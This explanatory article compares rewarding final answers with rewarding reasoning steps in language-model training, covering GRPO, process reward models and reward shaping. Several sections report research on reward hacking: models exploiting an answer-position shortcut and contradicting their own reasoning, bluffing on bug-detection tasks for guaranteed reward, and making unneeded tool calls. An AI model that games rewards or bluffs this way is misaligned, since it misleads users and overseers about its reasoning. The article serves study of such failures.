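# Rewarding the Final Answer or Each Step: What Each Teaches a Model

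## What is the difference between rewarding an answer and rewarding its steps?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. When given a math problem, most current models write out some working, called the chain of thought, before giving a final answer. A completion is everything the model writes in reply to one prompt, including the chain of thought and the final answer.

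A step is one part of the model's working, such as a line of algebra or, when the model operates software as an agent, a single action like running a command. The division into steps is rough. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of ways to judge written reasoning, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note that simple rules often split the text at each sentence or blank line, so the size of a step depends on how each model formats its text.

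Developers improve a model's reasoning partly by scoring what it writes and adjusting the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. They can score only the final answer, or they can score the steps. The scores can differ because a model can reach a right answer through faulty steps, which a developer who checks only answers will not notice.

### How a reward changes a model

A reward is a number that measures how good an output is. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, the model attempts the same problem several times and the developer's software scores the attempts. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its probabilities) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training a model towards correct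 answers to many questions, then repeating the process on the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times.

Suppose a model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Its average is 0.25. The right attempt has an advantage of 0.75, meaning that it did that much better than the model's average on the problem, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.25. For a prompt x and a completion y, the change in the weights θ is then proportional to

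A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

where A is the advantage and πθ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y. The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more probable. A positive advantage pushes the weights that way and a negative one pushes them back. Nothing in the expression refers to whether y is true or well argued. Any such information has to come in through A, so a great deal hangs on what the developer chose to score.

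### Marking the answer and marking the steps

A whole-response reward, also called an outcome reward, is one number for the entire completion, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is not. In Lambert's example, a model adds up the prime numbers below 20 and puts its result in a box. A short program extracts the result, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 if the two match. The intermediate additions don't affect the score. For code, the check is often a set of tests that run the model's program on inputs with known outputs. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It spread across the industry after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models that reason at length before answering, showed how effective it could be around the end of 2024.

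Step-level supervision, or process supervision, gives each step its own score or label. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison from DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues count the line that states the answer as a step, so scoring the steps normally includes scoring the answer. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining outcome and process rewards, defines an outcome reward R(x, y) as a function of the prompt and the whole completion, and a process reward r(x, y<t, yt) as a function of the prompt, the reasoning so far, and the current step.

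*When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades* (Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft, 2011) describes a hypothetical pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom. This gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. The same pupil turns 25/75 into 2/7 and 13/39 into 1/9, when both equal 1/3.

The trick of cancelling a shared digit hardly ever works. Apart from trivial cases, Weisstein's MathWorld entry *Anomalous Cancellation* lists exactly four proper fractions with a two-digit numerator and denominator where it does: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. (The last becomes 4/8, which is equal but not fully simplified.) A pupil who used the trick on a test containing only the other three would get full marks.

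If some other pupils also tried 16/64, a marker who looks only at answers and a marker who looks at each step would record the following.

| Work on the page | Answer-only mark | Step marks |
|---|---|---|
| 16/64: crosses out the 6s, writes 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 25/75: crosses out the 5s, writes 2/7 | 0 | 0 |
| 16/64: divides top and bottom by 16, writes 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 16/64: divides top and bottom by 8 to get 2/8, then writes 2/8 = 1/3 | 0 | 1, then 0 |

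The answer-only marker gives the same 1 to crossing out the 6s and to dividing by 16. The step marker records the crossing-out as a mistake on both fractions, and gives some credit to the pupil who divided correctly by 8 and then slipped. (Real graders disagree widely about what the crossed-out 1/4 deserves.)

That 1/4 is a flawed positive, which is a completion with the right final answer and at least one invalid step. Uesato and colleagues measure how common flawed positives are with the trace error, the share of correctly answered solutions whose reasoning contains a mistake.

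If a model takes the pupil's place, a whole-response reward makes crossing out digits more likely after 16/64 and less likely after 25/75, so what the model learns depends on which fractions it sees and what else it tries. A step marker discourages the trick every time. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve praise or blame for a result. With a single reward, the training procedure has to solve this whole problem, whereas a step marker solves part of it beforehand.

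### Models that do the marking

A verifier is any program or model that decides whether an answer or a step is correct. If there is an answer key, a few lines of code may be enough. Often there is no key, especially when a user asks a new question, and intermediate steps seldom have one. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate whether the answer or step is correct.

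An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution is correct. It trains on solutions that a person or, more often, a program has labelled right or wrong based on the final answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step, using labels from people or automatic procedures. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write a typical PRM's score for a step as a number between 0 and 1, computed from the problem and the solution up to that step.

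Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single score. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an influential OpenAI study, multiplied them together, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. A solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.16, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

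An ORM uses a solution's text to estimate whether it is correct, rather than checking it against an answer key, so it can be wrong. Some of its errors come from its training labels. As Lightman and colleagues point out, automatic grading counts a solution with the right answer as correct even if its reasoning is bad. An ORM trained on a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s would therefore learn that this step is fine.

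*VeriGate* describes PRMs as prone to bias and reward hacking, in which the model being trained produces text that scores well without being good. The paper considers a check of the final answer reliable and hard to exploit as long as the verifier can be trusted, but notes that it doesn't show which steps helped. Rewarding steps therefore gives the model more detailed feedback that may be less reliable.

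### Training a model and choosing among its answers

These scores have two uses, and people often quote results from one as if they applied to the other. The first is training, as described above. The second is best-of-N selection, in which software samples N completions, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this does not modify the underlying model at all.

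Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s in half its attempts and by dividing the top and bottom by 16 in the other half. If it makes ten attempts, at least one will almost always use proper division, and a good PRM can pick it. The user then sees sound working, but the model still crosses out digits half the time, as anyone who runs it without the PRM will see. Training against the PRM's scores aims to make the model do this less often. Rejection sampling combines the two approaches: developers select the best completions, then train the model to imitate them. It counts as training because it changes the model.

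*Let's Verify Step by Step* shows how easily using a reward model to train a model gets confused with using one to choose among its solutions. Lightman and colleagues say they did not try to improve the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning. They applied outcome and process supervision to the reward models, which they then tested by best-of-N selection. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), opens by describing a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and explains only further down that the results come from picking among many solutions. A reader who stopped at the first paragraph would wrongly think that OpenAI had rewarded the solution-writing model step by step. Uesato and colleagues used reward models for both training and selection, so readers need to check which use each of their figures describes.

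### A valid step and a useful step

Two developers who both score steps may be measuring different things. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish validity from utility, neither of which implies the other. A step is valid if it contains no error, meaning that its calculation is right or its statement follows from what came before. A step has utility if it helps to reach the correct final answer. Researchers often measure utility as the probability of reaching that answer from that point.

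A pupil simplifying 16/64 can cross out the 6s and get the correct answer, 1/4, even though the step is invalid. Multiplying the top and bottom by 3 to get 48/192 is valid, but it leaves the pupil further from finishing.

Both meanings are in current use. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a step's label is 1 if the step is valid given the preceding steps and 0 if not. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) defines a quantity called step efficacy instead. Let L_i be the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the correct answer once it has written i steps. The efficacy of step i is

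L_i − L_(i−1)

and it is positive when the step makes the correct answer more probable. By that measure, crossing out the 6s would very likely earn a good score.

Some step labels combine correctness and usefulness. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, defined as either a step with incorrect information or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Lightman and colleagues let annotators mark a step "neutral" if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, and postponed deciding how to treat those steps. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) observes that standard PRMs, built mainly to catch errors, often give good scores to valid but unnecessary steps. Whether a step score measures correctness or usefulness depends largely on how developers produce it.

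An outcome reward model (ORM) can also score every step. Because its labels come from final answers, each score estimates whether the solution will end up right, and so measures how useful the step is for getting there. Step-by-step scores therefore don't prove that anyone checked the steps for errors.

### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Both kinds of reward judge only the text a model writes, which may not show how it reached the answer. Suppose two pupils simplify 16/64 to 1/4. The first knows by heart that four 16s make 64, but crosses out the 6s as a joke. The second crosses out the 6s mentally, which isn't a valid method, and writes "divide by 16" because the teacher likes to see it. A teacher who marks the steps would fail the first pupil and pass the second, even though only the first knew the answer.

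Something similar can happen with a model. It computes its answer from both the question and the written steps, so the steps can influence the answer, but the answer doesn't necessarily depend on them. Lee and Hockenmaier describe shortcut reasoning, in which a model writes an invalid chain of thought and guesses the correct answer directly from the question. They also point out that researchers use "faithful" to mean either that the text is logically consistent with the question and the earlier steps, or that it accurately represents the model's internal process. A marker with only the text can check for consistency, but it is much harder to establish whether the text matches the process, and a high step score is not enough to do so.

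This matters to anyone who reads a model's working to decide whether to believe its answer. Uesato and colleagues note that it is easy to throw out solutions with wrong final answers but much harder to catch bad reasoning that leads to a right one. Such reasoning is harmful in teaching, where students are supposed to learn from the working. OpenAI had the broader worry that rewarding outcomes may reward a process nobody would approve of if they could see it.

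People had this problem long before they began training models. Teachers sometimes mark only answers, and colleagues and courts may judge a doctor by what happened to the patient. Psychologists call it outcome bias when someone judges a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. These human examples may or may not carry over to models. The questions for models are whether rewarding right answers is enough to get rid of tricks like crossing out the 6s, and whether rewarding steps gets rid of them or only produces working that pleases the marker.

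## How does one reward for a whole response reach each step?

When a developer checks only the final answer, a completion of several thousand tokens gets a single reward. The training software has to turn that number into a change in the probability of every token. The usual method gives every token in a completion the same credit. Individual steps therefore get too much or too little credit, and the method works only to the extent that these errors average out over many completions.

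### From one number to every token

Training aims to raise the model's average reward. For a prompt x, that average is

J(θ) = Σ πθ(y | x) · R(x, y)

where the sum runs over every completion y that the model could write. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient (the slope) of J is the sum of R(x, y) · ∇θ πθ(y | x). Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible completions. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way around the problem. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

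∇θ J = Σ πθ(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's possible completions, weighted by their probability, so we can estimate it by sampling a few completions and averaging R · ∇θ log πθ over them. This method, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

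log πθ(y | x) = log πθ(y₁ | x) + log πθ(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

The reward multiplies the whole sum, so it multiplies every token's term equally.

With rewards of 0 and 1, plain REINFORCE pushes up the probability of right answers and does nothing about wrong ones. Subtracting the model's average reward gives the advantage, which is negative for wrong answers. The subtraction makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It doesn't bias the estimate, because the probabilities of all possible completions add up to 1, so a constant push on everything the model writes has no effect on average.

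*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has since become a standard algorithm for training on verifiable rewards. GRPO gets its average from the model's own attempts. The model writes a group of G completions for the same problem, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and completion i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the completion gets this same value.

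Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 four times and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

| Completion | Reward | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses out the 6s, writes 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Divides top and bottom by 8 to get 2/8, then writes 2/8 = 1/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Subtracts 6 from top and bottom, writes 10/58 | 0 | −1 |
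| Divides top and bottom by 16, writes 1/4 | 1 | +1 |

The software reinforces crossing out the 6s exactly as much as dividing by 16. It also discourages the correct division by 8 because a later step contained a mistake.

GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting too far from where it started, but neither depends on whether a line is true. The original version divides each token's contribution by the length of the completion, so a token in a completion twice as long counts half as much. Some later versions drop this division.

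Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If one completion in four is right, its advantage is 0.75 before the division and 1.73 after. If one in eight is right, its advantage after the division is 2.65. A lucky guess on a hard problem therefore gets more credit than sound work on a problem the model usually solves.

### What averaging does to a flawed step

One group says little about any particular step, but training uses a great many. Suppose a model begins a certain problem in one of two ways, each half the time. After a sound first step it reaches the right answer 80% of the time, and after a flawed one 40% of the time. Its average reward is 0.6, so each right answer earns 0.4 and each wrong one −0.6 (leaving out the division by the standard deviation). The average credit for each first step is then

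sound: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = +0.2

flawed: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.2

The flawed step still gets positive credit in two attempts out of five, but over many attempts the software makes it less likely, without anyone having to look at the step.

Now suppose the only alternative to the flawed step succeeds 20% of the time. The average reward falls to 0.3, and the flawed step gets 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1. Training now makes the step more common, even though it contains the same mistake.

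A step gains credit when it beats the model's current average, whether or not it is valid. Shen and colleagues give the general definition. The advantage of an action (here, a step) is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the prompt and the text so far, V(s) is the average reward the model gets from that point, and Q(s, a) is the average it gets if it takes action a next. Both averages depend on what this particular model goes on to do. A valid step can lose credit because the model can't yet follow it up, as with a model that divides by 8 and then usually mishandles 2/8.

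The averages also change as the model learns. In the second example, as the model shifts towards the flawed step, its average rises towards 0.4 and the step's credit shrinks towards zero. The rewards then won't move the model off the flawed step unless it sometimes tries a better one. If it takes the sound step one time in ten, its average is 0.44, so the sound step gets a credit of +0.36 and the flawed one −0.04.

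### What a single number costs

Averaging takes many samples when a step has a small effect. In the first example, the two steps' success rates differ by 40 percentage points, which shows up quickly. If a step raises the chance of success only from 50% to 52%, the model needs about 5,000 attempts with the step and 5,000 without it before the difference is twice its standard error.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated the chance of success before and after each step in models' solutions to competition math problems, and found that most steps hardly changed it. GRPO still makes all of these steps more likely when the answer is right and less likely when it is wrong. These changes eventually cancel out, but until then they add noise, and longer completions add more of it.

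Completions have become much longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts a typical solution to a grade-school problem at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students. In one software engineering set-up, agents took about 64 turns and used 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent fails because of one bad tool call on its third turn, equal credit penalises dozens of good later actions as much as the bad call. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter completions.

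GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every completion gets the same reward. All the rewards then equal the mean, so every advantage is zero. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this happening in a group of G is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a problem the model solves 10% of the time, that is 66% with groups of four and 43% with groups of eight.

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers while training a model with 9 billion weights on grade-school word problems. Every answer failed in about 55% of the groups and every answer succeeded in another 14%, leaving fewer than a third to learn from. The formula would predict only 32% wasted groups if the model had the same 25% chance of solving every problem, but the problems varied widely in difficulty. In a measurement with groups of two, the model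 never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%.

After 200 rounds of training with groups of four, the model had gone from 25.5% to only 28.4% on the test problems. Groups of eight took it to 81.7%. Nie and colleagues also tried giving each right answer +1 and each wrong answer −1, whatever the rest of the group did. This reached 73.8% with groups of four and 85.8% with groups of eight. It works on a group that fails completely because pushing down every wrong completion leaves more probability for the others, including the right ones. (The starting score is oddly low, since the 7-billion-weight model in *DeepSeekMath* reached 88% on the same test in 2024. Some of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the form that the checker expects.)

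*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several other remedies, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO that finds groups with identical rewards and samples again. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no right completion and relative performance. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a weaker model will fail more problems whatever makes it weaker.

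Finally, a single reward for a whole response carries little information. A reward that can only be 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when the two values are equally likely. It carries about 0.47 bits if the model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time. For tasks where one attempt takes over a million tokens, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information at less than one bit per million tokens generated. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so it can learn something from every token. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) puts the upper limit for pretraining at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000.

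The blog post starts from the puzzle that reinforcement learning keeps succeeding despite this limit. The number of bits can't settle how much a model learns, because it leaves out what the bits are about. Much of what pretraining teaches is which of several near-synonyms a writer happened to choose, whereas the one bit from a math problem shows whether the model got it right. Still, one bit isn't enough to identify which of twenty steps went wrong, which would take something like a yes-or-no label for each step.

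### Finer credit from the same final answers

Developers can give each step its own credit without anyone judging the steps. What they need is V(s), the model's chance of ending up right from each point in its working. The credit for a step is then the change in that chance:

A_t = V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at the start, still 50% after its first step, and 90% after its second and third steps, and then gives the right answer. The steps get 0, +0.4 and 0, and the final answer gets +0.1. These add up to 0.5, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.5. Most of that amount goes to the second step, whereas GRPO would have given all of it (before scaling) to every token.

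The older way to estimate V is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that many developers used before GRPO, works this way. The software can compare the critic's estimate with the final result, which is accurate on average but noisy, or with the critic's own estimate one step later, which is less noisy but carries over the critic's errors. PPO usually blends the two, and a setting called λ controls the mix.

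All of this depends on a good critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested one by having a 7-billion-weight model finish the same partial solution 256 times and counting how often it got the right answer, which gives a close estimate of the true V. They then sampled five next steps from one point and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance. It was also less accurate later in a solution, perhaps because early steps are more alike across solutions and so easier to memorize. A standard check of the critic's quality had shown nothing wrong. These results help explain why GRPO could drop the critic without doing worse, saving the memory that a second large network would need.

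Their own method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with sampled completions. It has the model finish the response from a given step nine times and uses the share of right answers as V. (Researchers also use such completions to make training labels for process reward models.) Restarting from the middle is easy with text, because it only requires feeding the first part back in. The model doesn't train on the extra completions.

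In tests on grade-school and competition math, VinePPO beat both PPO and GRPO. Each round of VinePPO took up to twice as long as a round of PPO for the 7-billion-weight model, and up to five times as long for a smaller one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the total time for the larger model and a third for the smaller. VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated V, so this is good evidence that assigning credit more accurately speeds up learning.

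The method is less practical for long completions. If the number of steps grows with the length, and each step needs continuations that run to the end, the compute required grows roughly with the square of the length. Agents are also harder to restart halfway through a task, because the files and web pages they were working on must be restored. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main contribution is a new way to assign credit, and more than half of them deal with agents.

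In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper method for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). After the model has written a completion, the software runs the same model over the text a second time, now with the correct answer included in the prompt. Some tokens become more probable when the model can see the answer and others less. In a right completion, the tokens that became more probable get extra credit. In a wrong one, the tokens that became less probable get extra blame. The weight for each token is

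w_t = (P_with answer / P_without answer)^(sign of A)

and the software keeps it between 0.8 and 1.2 before multiplying it by the completion's usual advantage. In an example that Yang and colleagues show, a model misreads a diagram and writes "3x = 28.5", and most of the blame falls on that line and on the wrong answer that follows from it.

Earlier work had trained the model to imitate its answer-reading copy directly. When Yang and colleagues tried this, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 rounds and then declined, and the model began to cite a "reference solution" that it could not see. Their version avoids this because only the final answer determines whether a token's probability goes up or down. It averaged 56.2% on five tests of reasoning about images, against 53.9% for GRPO and 51.5% for the untrained model. This gain came from a small change in how credit is assigned. The software starts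 with an even mix of the new weights and equal credit, so a token's credit moves by at most 10%, and it phases the new weights out over the first 50 of 200 rounds. *CAST* (2026) points out that because the weights multiply GRPO's advantage, they have little effect when a whole group succeeds or fails.

Credit based on final answers, however finely it is divided among steps, measures how much a step helps reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid. So none of these methods would discourage crossing out the 6s in 16/64. If all nine of VinePPO's continuations from that point end in 1/4, the step has a value of 1 and earns more credit than it would if the credit were spread over the rest of the working. Self-distilled RLVR can change how much credit the step gets, but that credit is always positive when the final answer is right.

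### Rewards for steps that don't change the goal

A developer can also add rewards for steps to the reward for the final answer, but doing this carelessly can change what the model learns to do. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point for every move and gets 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the cyclist can gain points forever by riding in circles. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards its goal and it rode in circles around the starting point.

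The designer could have avoided this by also taking away 3 points for each move back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this into a general rule, called potential-based shaping. The developer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that gives a number to every situation s. The extra reward for an action a that leads from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

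Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. It is often 1 for language models.

The proof is short when γ = 1. The extra rewards over a whole completion are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on, so they add up to the last potential minus the first. If the last potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every completion of that prompt therefore loses the same amount, and the best one is still the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves the same for policies (a policy is a way of choosing actions, here the model itself). Each policy's average reward falls by the same constant, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other kind of extra reward comes with this guarantee.

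*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that even an inaccurate potential can't change which policy is best, provided that the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end. It may still slow learning.

A good potential is the model's chance of success, V. With Φ = V, the extra reward for a step is the rise or fall in that chance, which is the credit that VinePPO estimates. This step credit can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, shows that the true advantages stay the same, so any gain comes from estimating them with less noise. That requires software that credits each step separately. GRPO in its basic form would gain nothing, because it adds up the rewards for each completion and subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant that the extra rewards add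 to every total.

The guarantee is less certain when the potential changes during training, as the model's chance of success does. *Length Value Model* (2026), which uses a prediction of the remaining length as its potential, recommends keeping the predictor fixed, because the standard result doesn't directly cover one that changes along with the model. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof that allows the potential to change over time. The two positions are compatible as long as the software uses the same version of Φ for all of a prompt's completions, because the terms then still cancel.

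Credit for validity, by contrast, is meant to change which policy is best. Suppose a model has a shortcut that gives the right answer 80% of the time by invalid steps, and a sound method that it carries out without mistakes 60% of the time and otherwise gets wrong. If the developer gives one point for each right final answer, the shortcut averages 0.8 points and the sound method 0.6. If the developer adds half a point for each right answer reached with no invalid step, the sound method averages 0.9 and the shortcut stays at 0.8.

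The same freedom also allows unwanted changes. If each valid step earns 0.1 and the right answer earns 1, a model can triple the top and bottom of 16/64 twelve times and collect 1.2 points without ever giving the right answer. Simplifying the fraction in one valid step earns only 1.1. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favor longer attempts, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score best. The version of GRPO for step scores in *DeepSeekMath* has no protection against this. It rescales a process reward model's scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onwards, and the terms in that sum don't have to cancel.

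A developer could limit the harm from the process reward model's mistakes by using it as a potential, rewarding only the changes in its score. But the model being trained would have no lasting reason to prefer dividing by 16 over crossing out the 6s, because both give 1/4 and every completion's total would shift by the same amount. To make the sound method score higher even where the trick works, the developer has to give up the guarantee.

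## When is answer-only reward enough to teach sound reasoning?

Rewarding final answers teaches a model to reason soundly if sound reasoning produces more right answers than any other approach the model tries, and if the model gets some right answers to begin with. Both conditions depend heavily on the training problems.

### When a trick beats a sound method

Suppose a model simplifies fractions either by crossing out a shared digit or by dividing the top and bottom by a common factor. Crossing out gives the right answer on a share q of the training problems. Division is valid, but the model sometimes makes mistakes, so it gets the right answer with probability s. If each right answer earns one point, crossing out averages q points per problem and division averages s, so training favors division only if s is greater than q.

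Suppose q is 0.4. If the model is bad at division, with s = 0.3, crossing out earns more than the model's average reward, so training makes the trick more common. If the model is already good at division, with s = 0.9, division earns more than the average, so training on the same problems with the same reward teaches the sound method instead.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on training with unreliable checkers, gives a more general version of this rule. It defines J as the probability that a checker passes a correct completion minus the probability that it passes an incorrect one. Training drives out incorrect completions if J is positive, with the checker's errors mainly slowing the process, but they come to dominate if J is negative. In tests on programming tasks with artificial checking errors, the outcome switched at J = 0, as predicted. An answer key is also an unreliable checker of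 methods. It passes division with probability s and crossing out with probability q, so J is −0.1 when s is 0.3 and +0.5 when s is 0.9.

This comparison assumes that the model can't predict where the trick will work. A model that can predict this earns more by using both methods. On 16/64, for example, crossing out always earns 1 point, while division averages 0.9. Crossing out on the 40% of problems where it works and dividing on the rest averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94, against 0.9 for always dividing. So even when s is high, answer-only reward discourages the trick only on the problems where it fails.

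The success rate s also rises with practice, so the sound method may catch up. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this with models that judge whether a Python function has a bug. The model can answer "correct", which earns b points without any check, or it can answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the function fail, which earns r points if the input works. On a buggy function, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b points. An honest attempt averages p × r points, where p is the probability that the model finds a working input, so training should favor honesty when pr/b is above 1.

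Across seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and grade-school math, no run that started above this threshold ended with the model mostly taking the guaranteed reward. Some runs that started slightly below it also stayed honest. In four runs on logic puzzles with pr/b = 0.95, the model drifted towards bluffing, but its honest attempts improved soon enough that it ended up answering honestly 68–85% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov compared these with runs that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the attempt was valid. The average reward was the same at first, but improving did not increase it, and all of these runs collapsed into bluffing.

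This suggests teaching the sound method before the trick can earn reward. On harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, models that first trained without reward for bluffs stayed at least 67% honest once bluffs were rewarded. Models that trained at that ratio from the start were at most 47% honest after 160 rounds. A developer teaching fractions could likewise leave out fractions like 16/64 until the model divides reliably. Raising the reward for honest answers has a limit, because at a ratio of 3 both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

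### Shortcuts in the training problems

If a shortcut works on every training problem, q is 1 and no method can score higher in training. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar created this situation in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They turned grade-school word problems into multiple-choice questions, made option A the right answer every time, and then tested the trained models with the options shuffled. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what guessing would give. The same model got 67% right when the options were also shuffled in training.

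The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. They may have been right so often from the start that most groups of answers had identical rewards, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. But size did not always prevent a decline. A Llama model with 8 billion weights fell from 82% to 31%.

Some models still reasoned correctly but then chose A. A language model acting as judge found this on 66% of the test questions for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. A cruder check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, gave 19%. The reward depended on the chosen letter and the format, so nothing in training required the choice to match the reasoning. Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for another 200 rounds on shuffled questions. By the judge's count, this almost completely fixed the problem in the 3-billion-weight model, but the 1.5-billion-weight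 model still contradicted its own reasoning on 25% of questions, compared with 11% for the version that never had the shortcut.

Real training data is more likely to contain shortcuts that work most of the time. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 math problems, where running Python code helps. They attached an irrelevant tag to the factual questions. When they later added it to math problems, the model searched the web up to 39 percentage points more often. An unneeded search often doesn't harm the final answer, so answer-only reward does little to discourage it.

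With one of the tags, the habit appeared when at least 80% of the tagged training questions called for a search, and largely vanished at 70% and below. Each result comes from a single short run, so the exact threshold may not hold elsewhere. The habit formed for web search, which the model learned to use well, but not for Python, where it made little progress. So a model that is good at a task can still learn a shortcut that doesn't lower its reward. A form of step-level supervision brought the tag's effect close to zero without lowering accuracy. In it, another language model judged each tool call and took off half a point if the call was unnecessary.

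### Why easy problems matter

A developer who removes every shortcut can still fail if the problems are too hard for the model to learn from. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved this for a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network gets the links of two separate chains in scrambled order and a starting point on one of them, and has to name the end of that chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one step for chains of every length, so the network has to write out intermediate points. Only the final answer earns a reward.

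If a fixed share of the training examples start close to the end of their chain, training teaches the network to follow the links one at a time. The amount of training needed grows with the square of the chain's length. The method also works from starting points the network never saw in training. The network learns this method even though it could have received nearly as much reward by moving back and forth until it reached the right end.

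If every example starts far from the end, the network barely changes until the amount of training is exponential in the chain's length. An untrained network will probably jump between the chains before it reaches the end, and after that it is equally likely to finish at either end. Slightly better steps therefore hardly affect its reward, so there is almost no gradient. Examples that start near the end don't have this problem, because a single good step can decide the answer.

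Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. They tested it on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

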